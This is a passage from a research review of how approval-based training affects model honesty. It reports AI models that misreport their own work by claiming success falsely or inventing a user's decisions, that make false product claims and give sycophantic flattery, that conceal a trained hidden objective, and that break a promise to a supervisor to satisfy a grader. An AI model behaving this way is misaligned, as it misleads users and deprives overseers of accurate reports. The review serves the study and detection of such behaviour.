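| Multiple-choice science | People's own estimates of difficulty | The speed of light in moving glass | 72 |
| Rearranging or extracting information | Longer texts and more changes | Finding the domain in an email address | 39 |

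The researchers sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses include refusals and text that doesn't answer the question. Larger models with further training gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, because avoidance fell sharply and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family. Errors increased on harder questions, but avoidance seldom increased much. The models also made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

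When the raw models avoided a question, it was rarely out of caution. They tended to produce text that nobody could read as an answer. When the later models avoided a question, they more often said they didn't know. But nonsense is easy to reject, so replacing it with plausible wrong answers can mislead more people.

Suppose an older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and avoids answering 40. A newer one answers 50 correctly and 45 wrongly, and avoids 5. If people accept 40% of the wrong answers from either model and never accept an avoidant response, they accept 12 wrong answers from the older model and 18 from the newer one. If avoidant responses count as wrong, the false positive rate rises from 17% (12 of 70) to 36% (18 of 50), even though the newer model's wrong answers are no more convincing.

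In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people recruited online, most of them not experts, to judge models' responses. Participants could call a response correct, incorrect or avoidant, or say that they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. For other questions, people's checks were dependable at almost no level of difficulty. Models made more mistakes on harder questions, but people didn't reject more answers to match, even though they could tell that the questions were hard. The researchers broke these results down by difficulty and not by how developers had trained each model, so the results don't show whether a wrong answer from a later model was more convincing than one from a raw model.

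Wrong answers rose even though the questions were the same, so harder tasks can't explain the increase. Leftover errors don't fully explain it either, because the later models gave wrong answers where the earlier ones had given none. This may be concealment only in the weak sense that a model trained to answer every question will sometimes answer wrongly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers encouraged this by penalising answers that hedged.

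The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The GPT models differ in size and data, and OpenAI trained two of them on example answers and highly rated outputs without reinforcement learning. The BLOOM and LLaMA families include nine pairs of raw and further-trained models with the same pretraining. But the further training used a mixture of tasks and no human feedback in the six BLOOM pairs, and combined RLHF with other safety training in the three LLaMA pairs. Incorrect answers also became more common among raw models as developers used more computation, so training on approval can't be the only cause of the increase.

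The study includes no models newer than 2023 and excludes models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, so its error rates are out of date. Later experiments have mostly used small open models, but they reveal more about causes because they compare the same model before and after a particular kind of training.

### Confidence before and after training

People can catch a wrong answer more easily if the model signals doubt. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" and says that further training reduced its calibration. The pretrained and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the loss of calibration is unlikely to come from a change in which questions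 the model could answer.

The RLHF objective can cause this loss by itself. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the reward model scores the likelier answer 0.2 points higher. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times 7.4 \approx 17, \qquad \frac{17}{17+1} \approx 94\%$$

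If this happens on many similar questions, the model gives its preferred answer a 94% probability but is still right only 70% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also been through direct preference optimization. The paper attributes this to pretraining and imitation rewarding a model for giving accurate probabilities, which preference training doesn't do. The comparison separates preference training from the earlier stages, but only for one series of models.

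Calibration can still improve from one generation of models to the next. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, the answer was right 93% of the time. At similar confidence, GPT-3.5's answers were right 55% of the time.

Most users see a model's words but not its probabilities. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked open models to answer commonsense questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models gave a wide range of scores before preference training and mostly high scores after.

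To find out why, the researchers gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even when the original data marked the answer as worse. The copies differed only in their scores, so neither leftover errors nor harder tasks can explain the preference. But data for training reward models seldom contain such scores, and the test doesn't show that people would react to them similarly.

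Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their measurements are mixed. They used six sets of questions, each answered with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed in 9 of the 12 tests of Llama 3 8B and widened slightly in most of the tests of Mistral 7B.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can narrow without confidence becoming more informative. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's gap fell from 44 to 26 percentage points while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If a model's stated confidence is always close to 100%, the gap narrows whenever accuracy rises. After training, Llama's stated confidence still gave users almost no help in finding its wrong answers. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence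 only 52% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 51% before training.

The researchers then adjusted the reward model to favour high confidence in the answer raters preferred from each pair and low confidence in the other. Llama's gap on the common-sense questions was 12 points after training with this reward model and 22 points with the ordinary one, at almost the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias toward confidence contributes to overconfidence. However, because the method uses preference data rather than gold labels, it would also favour high confidence in wrong answers that raters preferred.

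### Claims made without regard to truth

*Machine Bullshit* tests whether a model will misstate information it has been given. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. In a simulated shop, an assistant could see information about three products, while the customer could see only their prices. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about that feature. They measured how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

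| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, false claims about missing features became almost six times as common, and the model made them in many cases where it had previously told the truth. The share of missing features that it correctly reported as missing fell from 62% to 26%. Harder tasks can't explain this change because the scenarios were the same, and errors left over from before training can't explain an increase.

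The model doesn't seem to have become much more confused about the products. The researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about their features and used its probabilities as an estimate of what it believed. They compared these with its claims using a "Bullshit Index":

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. The index is 0 if claims follow the probabilities perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. A model that had only learned to say yes would also score close to 1, so a high score isn't evidence of a plan to deceive. But the results are evidence of concealment in the sense used here, because customers couldn't see the information that would have exposed the false claims.

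*RLHS* trained its models on feedback from Llama 3.1 70B rather than from people. Llama played the customer and compared conversations before finding out whether the purchase met the customer's needs. People who later used an assistant trained this way gave it an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 right after deciding whether to buy. Once buyers learned whether the product had what they wanted, the average rating fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%.

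This is close to the test proposed earlier, in which raters judge an answer again after learning whether it is correct. Much of the first rating depended on customers not knowing the outcome. A model trained on feedback given after the outcome avoided the drop, with ratings of 3.69 at first and 3.71 later. But the researchers didn't ask people to rate the assistant before RLHF, so the study doesn't show how much RLHF increased customers' regret.

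The shop is also an extreme case, since customers could not check a claim before buying. When the assistant gave advice in many other roles, each kind of misleading language the researchers measured rose by about 8 to 10% after RLHF, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop.

### Whether models report their own failures

People don't need to find an error if the model reports it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models keep reporting their errors during reinforcement learning. The study used verifiable rewards, so it shows what happens to admissions of failure when the reward ignores them, but not how human approval affects them.

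In the main task, a model had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to admit when it had failed. They then trained it 20 separate times, rewarding it only for solving the problem. The runs ended with similar success rates, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, compared with 68% before this training. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below it, so the training did not consistently make the model conceal more of its failures.

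Depending on the run, 9–28% of the model's failures included a false claim of success. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the range was 2–59%. A developer who looked only at success rates would miss these differences.

Tiny differences in training changed how often models admitted failures. When the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters rounding, the share of failures admitted varied from 19% to 85%. Use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question," was similarly unstable. After training, some models never used it and others used it 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, models from nearly every run followed the rule. If training leaves a behaviour unspecified, it can apparently become either more or less common.

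The reward may also unintentionally discourage admissions, which appear only in failed attempts. Training that makes those attempts less likely can make the admissions less likely too. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding admissions from this effect raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. Larger experiments didn't show that shielding made the runs reliably more alike, so this effect doesn't explain most of the variation between them.

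All 20 runs used the same problems, and the variation remained after the researchers adjusted for which problems the models failed. Harder tasks and leftover errors are therefore poor explanations for it. A model that didn't mention its mistake may have been concealing it or may have failed to detect it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied only to failed answers in the right format, made the training runs more similar. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it also cut the share of failures with false claims of success from 27% to 14%, and the share that the model did not mention from 21% to 2%. The penalty works much like the KL penalty in RLHF, so it can preserve a tendency to report failure only if the starting model has one. The penalty also reduced the smaller model's success rate.

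Human approval could push admissions of failure more consistently in one direction, because raters react to them. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an admitted failure, their approval would tend to push every run towards concealment, though instructions to value admissions could help preserve them. Smaller experiments with models from the Gemma and Phi families didn't show the same large variation between runs.

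## How to measure whether training exploits raters

False claims of success varied widely between Feng and colleagues' training runs, none of which used human raters. A change in a model's errors after training is therefore weak evidence that raters caused it. To show that training exploits raters, researchers have to show that raters make a certain mistake, that training on their judgments produces more outputs that trigger it, and that approval rises for this reason. Each of the main research designs covers only some of these requirements.

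| Design | What do raters respond to? | What does training change? | Does it compare approval with correctness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of preference data | Correlations only | Not tested | Only with gold labels |
| Controlled edit to one feature | Shows cause and effect | Not tested | Only with gold labels |
| Before-and-after study | Unclear without further tests | Tested | Yes |
| Sandwiching | Unclear without further tests | Tested only if the model trains on non-experts' judgments | Yes |
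| Model trained to please a grader | Researchers choose what the grader rewards | Tested for that model | Usually no human raters |

Audits of preference data, such as the analyses of Chatbot Arena votes, can cover a huge number of judgments but can't establish cause and effect. Controlled edits, such as Goldberg and colleagues' padded peer reviews, can establish it, but neither method shows whether a model would learn to pad its answers.

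### Why a higher false positive rate is not enough

Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, using gold labels and raters who didn't know which version they were judging. Flaws in the training setup make the results on the reading task hard to interpret. Even with a sound setup, a higher false positive rate would not prove that the model had learned to persuade. Counting only questions that both versions got wrong doesn't solve this, because the two versions can still give different wrong answers.

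Suppose a starting model and two trained models all get the same 100 questions wrong. Some of their answers contradict themselves, which raters usually notice.

| | Wrong answers that contradict themselves | Approval of those answers | Approval of other wrong answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Trained model A | 10% | 10% | 70% | 64% |
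| Trained model B | 50% | 30% | 98% | 64% |

Model A has mostly stopped contradicting itself, but raters are no more likely than before to believe its answers, whether or not they contain contradictions. Training on true correctness might have had the same effect. Model B contradicts itself as often as the starting model, but raters believe both kinds of answer more often. Model B's results are much better evidence of learned persuasion than Model A's, but the false positive rate doesn't distinguish the two models.

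Researchers can separate the two effects if they sort the errors into kinds. Let $s_k$ be the share of wrong answers of kind $k$ before training and $a_k$ the share of those that raters approve, with $s'_k$ and $a'_k$ for the same shares after training. The change in the false positive rate is then

$$\sum_k (s'_k - s_k)\,a_k + \sum_k s'_k\,(a'_k - a_k)$$

The first sum is the effect of the model making different kinds of error, and the second is the effect of raters believing the same kinds of error more often. The sums are 24 points and 0 for model A, and 0 and 24 points for model B. Model A may still be exploiting raters, because its approval rose without its answers becoming more correct, but this result isn't evidence that it argues more persuasively.

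The false positive rate can even rise because the model's work has improved. A program counts as wrong if it fails even one official test. Suppose a rater runs three tests chosen at random and approves any program that passes them all. A program that fails 60% of possible tests gets approved 6% of the time, and one that fails 10% gets approved 73% of the time. Both count as wrong, but the second is much closer to being right. This can't explain the pair of programs described earlier, where the trained model's program passed fewer of the official tests, but it could explain others.

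### Sandwiching

Gold labels identify wrong outputs, but they don't measure how much better a model would be if its supervisors knew more. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to train or steer the model without the experts' help. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts compare the result with a model trained under expert supervision.

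In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and professional subjects, and the other answered QuALITY reading questions with a five-minute limit.

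| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. On the exam questions, access to the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, but accuracy rose less. When the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

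The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for doing better alone than the model. This made sense for the design, but it may have hidden cases where the model's help was useless. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, unlike a real supervisor.

Nobody trained the model on the participants' judgments, so the experiment shows how well people can use an unreliable model, not whether training exploits them. To test that, researchers could follow the original proposal and train one copy on non-experts' approval and another on experts' approval, then have experts assess both. But non-experts' random mistakes can also make training less effective. A third copy, trained on expert judgments with enough random errors added to match the non-experts' accuracy, would show how much of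 the gap between the first two comes from the pattern of the non-experts' mistakes rather than their frequency.

In one example of the approach, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has non-experts describe software they want, and a model turns the description into a requirements document. Judging the document instead of the finished code avoids confusing a misunderstood request with a programming bug.

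### A model built to please a reward model

Researchers can also train a model to have the fault they want to study, then see whether others can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models. They first trained it on generated articles, memos and abstracts describing 52 fictional errors. One error was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The team then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors.

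The model also began to exploit the other five biases much more often, although this training had never rewarded it for doing so. When a news article in the prompt described a new reward-model bias, the model tended to follow that too, more than when the article attributed a bias to another group, such as mathematicians. A model that had only picked up 47 habits would have done neither. Without the documents, the effect was much weaker, so what the model had learned about reward models' errors seems to have mattered.

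The team also trained the model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to investigate it.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Same, but without sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send the model prompts | No | More than 70 |

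A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The first team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and saw a feature linked to reward-model bias become active. That led them to the documents about the fictional errors, which made up only 0.01% of the pretraining data they had received. The other successful teams found the same documents in other ways.

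*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. This model also exploited errors that the reward had not covered. After it was trained to conceal its objective, the model almost never admitted it, even when the automated questioner had been given the objective. Asking a model whether it exploits its reward is therefore an unreliable test.

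The audit was easier than a real one in an important way, because the training data explicitly described the errors, whereas nobody writes down most of the mistakes that human raters make. The experiment also had no human raters, and adding chocolate to a recipe where it doesn't belong would be unlikely to fool one. The experiment shows that a model can move from exploiting particular errors to pleasing a grader in general, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

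### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a model's grader rewards what its developers want, good behaviour doesn't show which of them the model follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes these cases by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. A model "believes" something here if it acts as though it were true. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

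They train one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and the developer prefers single ones. The other copy learns the reverse. If $f$ is the style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the first copy uses $f$ after learning that the grader wants it and the developer doesn't. The second term is how often the other copy uses it. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the developer's. Teaching the model only about the grader's preference would give an ambiguous result, because a model that learned that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that the developer does too.

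For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate $R$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting, because a style that a model already uses 95% of the time can gain only five percentage points, while its log-odds can rise without limit.

They applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

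In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
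|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap rises from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to favour a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other evaluations, a model trained to favour users still sided slightly with the grader. The method also gave larger gaps for models after Redwood Research had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to cheat on the tests. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 points to 86. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

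The grader in these documents is an automated program, not a person, so the o3 result doesn't show a model exploiting human mistakes. Researchers could adapt the method by using documents in which paid annotators reward confident answers but users want doubts stated openly. But a model can exploit raters without having any beliefs about them, so a gap of zero would not rule out exploitation.

### What a strong study would need

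A convincing study would start with questions that the model can answer from its input. Before training, researchers would check that the policy and the reward model both see the evidence needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues showed how much this can matter by restoring the missing passages to the reading task.

Researchers would then train some copies of the model on approval and others on true correctness. In the reading task, the control's reward depended only on choosing the correct answer, so training did not encourage good arguments. A better control would score right answers with the same reward model as the approval run and give wrong answers the lowest possible score. Both runs would reward convincing arguments for right answers, but only the approval run would reward them for wrong answers. If the false positive rate rose from 40% to 64% in the approval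 run and to 52% in the control, rewarding approval instead of correctness would account for only 12 of the 24 points.

Each kind of training would need several runs, because the results of a single pair of runs could differ by chance. Chandna and colleagues' runs with longer passages each took about three days on eight A100 processors, so five runs of each kind would take about a month on the same hardware.

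Researchers would randomly assign outputs to raters and hide which model wrote them. They would recruit both experts and non-experts and randomly assign them time limits of, say, 3 or 30 minutes. If the effect disappeared among experts with 30 minutes, better rating conditions might be enough to fix the problem. If it persisted, developers would need another source of reward.

The study would also have to compare errors that are similarly hard to check. Someone who doesn't know which model made an error could restate it in one plain sentence, and experts could rate how hard that sentence is to check. This would be better than timing how long experts take to find the error in the original answer. A persuasive argument makes an error take longer to find, so matching errors on that time would remove part of the effect under study. Researchers could also rewrite the starting model's errors in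 the trained model's style. If raters approved the same errors more often in the new wording, the wording would be the cause.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 64% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluation needs about 65 independent judgments of wrong answers per model. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385. Testing whether more time changes the effect by 10 points would take roughly four times as many judgments as detecting a 10-point effect.

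## What is known about current frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable ones available, and their developers keep the models and training data private. Outside researchers therefore can't change one reward, retrain the model and see what happens, as they can with a small open model. Most of what is known comes from developers' own accounts, public votes, users' experience and logs of real work. Very little of this evidence compares approval with gold labels.

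*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT. After training a model on example answers from people and existing models, the company applies reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI writes that the choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the final model, but it doesn't give the weights or say how much of the total comes from paid annotators, model graders or verifiable rewards. No leading developer seems to publish a full breakdown for a current model.

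Outsiders can observe a model's behaviour but usually have to guess which reward produced it. In two cases, OpenAI investigated the cause and published its findings.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

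This can happen even if none of the existing rewards is faulty. In an invented example, the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and a reward based on thumbs ratings scores it 1.5 points above. If the thumbs reward carries 30% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.25 points behind overall. If it carries 50%, the flattering answer is 0.25 points ahead. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy lowers the likelihood of the flattering answer relative to the candid one by a factor of about 12 in the first case and raises it by the same factor in the second.

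OpenAI tested the update before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how people used the product, so they relied on much the same reactions as the new reward. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against evaluating a model with the people whose ratings trained it. The expert testers knew OpenAI's rules for model behaviour well, so they judged by a different standard.

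OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block future launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good.

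OpenAI's update, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, is the clearest public case of ordinary people's reactions pushing a widely used model in a direction its developer didn't want. But the update also included other changes, such as to memory and the freshness of the data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from that reward. OpenAI also didn't report whether users still approved of the answers later, so it isn't clear how much of their approval was a mistake and how much came from liking flattery.

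### Public votes and Llama 4

In the same month, Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score on Chatbot Arena that came from an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. They then added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

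The gap between second and 32nd place suggests that tuning a model for votes can change its rank far more than the style adjustments described earlier, which moved models by up to 12 places. It also shows that a leaderboard position may not carry over to the model people can download. But Meta didn't publish how it had tuned the experimental version, so the votes may reflect real improvements as well as a more appealing manner. Nobody compared the votes with gold labels either, so it's unknown how often voters preferred a wrong answer.

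### A learned reward and the goblins

A stranger case involved a reward for personality. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose.

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher.

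OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs with and without that prompt. As in the filtering examples, some outputs that scored well then became example answers for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of the creatures among the examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but that model mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had.

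People noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins and complained, so this looks more like a flaw in the reward than in the raters. OpenAI doesn't say whether human ratings went into the personality reward, or whether people preferred answers with goblins when they judged them one at a time. They might have, since OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and a rater who sees one answer can't tell that the model uses the same joke everywhere. Ratings of individual answers can miss any habit that is a fault only because the model repeats it too often.

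The case is harmless but not very reassuring. OpenAI measured the rise in November 2025, retired the personality in March 2026 and began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It could trace the habit by searching for a handful of words, which it couldn't do for a tendency to sound too certain or to leave out bad news.

### Overselling on work that is hard to check

Coding agents are models that edit files, run commands and then tell the user what they have done. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes a good deal of overselling by these agents, meaning that they report work as more complete or successful than it is. His account is based mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

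In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program interruptible and convert it to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model also didn't add support for interruptions or run any tests. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

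In another case, a model ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. A third model wrote questions that were meant to require several steps of reasoning but gave away an intermediate answer. It presented a tidy sample without mentioning the problem, then identified it immediately when asked if there were any issues.

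Greenblatt also had other copies of the model review the work. Their reviews were reasonably accurate in simple cases, but the reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups that presented a failed task as a success, occasionally even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so the reviews could be a poor measure of real progress. He saw more cheating when he ran several attempts and kept the best. This resembles best-of-$n$ sampling with a grader that can be fooled, and it requires no further training.

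He cautions that his use is unusual. He gives models very hard tasks, often difficult to check, and lets them work for long periods without supervision. He expects much less overselling when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary software. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex had these problems to a lesser degree but was less competent on loosely specified work.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost eliminated. Both forecasts assume tasks as demanding for future models as his were for these models. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and no program can check the result. The year ends in April 2027, so it is too early to score either forecast.

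### How often agents oversell in real sessions

One researcher's experience can't show how common overselling is. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), inspired by Greenblatt's account, looked for overselling in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that programmers had agreed to share, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff.

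Transluce, a research organisation, used Claude Opus 5 to grade each session. The grader collected the agent's claims about its work and compared them with the commands the agent had run and the results it had seen. A session counted as overselling if a reasonable user would get too favourable an impression and the agent could easily have given an accurate report. A session counted as severe if the agent blatantly misled the user or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it.

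| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply 16 times. Each time, the agent made up a specific choice, and it saved the list as the user's decisions. The user found out only when they wondered why the agent hadn't asked them anything.

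Most of the cases in the 34.7% were much milder. The grader also counted claims that were unsupported but possibly true, such as "verified working" for a page the agent could not open, as well as claims about side issues and claims that the agent later corrected. So the figure is not the share of sessions in which an agent made a false claim, let alone the share in which a user believed one. However, some misleading reports probably went undetected, because Transluce found that the grader had difficulty spotting lies of omission, which required it to notice what was missing from a whole session.

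The rates in the two collections differ sixfold, but so did the people, tasks and instructions, so neither is a reliable estimate of the typical rate. Transluce cautions against comparing models for the same reason. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 oversold in 34% and 35% of public sessions, and the newer Opus 4.7 in 17% (8 of 46), but people may have given Opus 4.7 different work.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that follows changes over time. It analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, so the two studies partly overlap. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Two experts checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. In 23% of the 16,118 episodes, an agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

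Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Misreporting may still have become less frequent overall. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share involving misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, misreporting would fall from 2 to 1.5 episodes per 100 messages. Tang and colleagues also analysed agents built into code editors and command-line agents separately, and the growth in share was not statistically significant in either group.

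The overall fall is also hard to interpret. Command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, and developers objected less than half as often per message to command-line agents as to agents in editors, so part of the fall may reflect the shift to command-line agents. More importantly, the study includes only failures that developers noticed and mentioned, so it misses cases where an agent's false report convinced the developer.

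### What developers' own tests report

Developers test new models for honesty before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. According to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was less likely to invent facts or flatter users than earlier Anthropic models and other companies' frontier models. A single honesty rate depends heavily on which questions the developer asks, so more detailed results are more useful.

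*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary, lists such results for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. The figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better. The earlier score is the best among the previous Claude models in the summary's comparison.

| Test | Best earlier score | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | about 46% | 70.2% |
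| Honesty about questions with false premises | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Honesty when needed information is missing | 80.8% | 93.8% |

The largest gain was in knowledge, which leaves a model with fewer gaps to cover up. Honesty under pressure didn't change. The test in the last row measures the behavior closest to overselling. Earlier models often invented the output of tools they didn't have, whereas Mythos Preview responded that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. The failure rate on that test fell from 19.2% to 6.2%.

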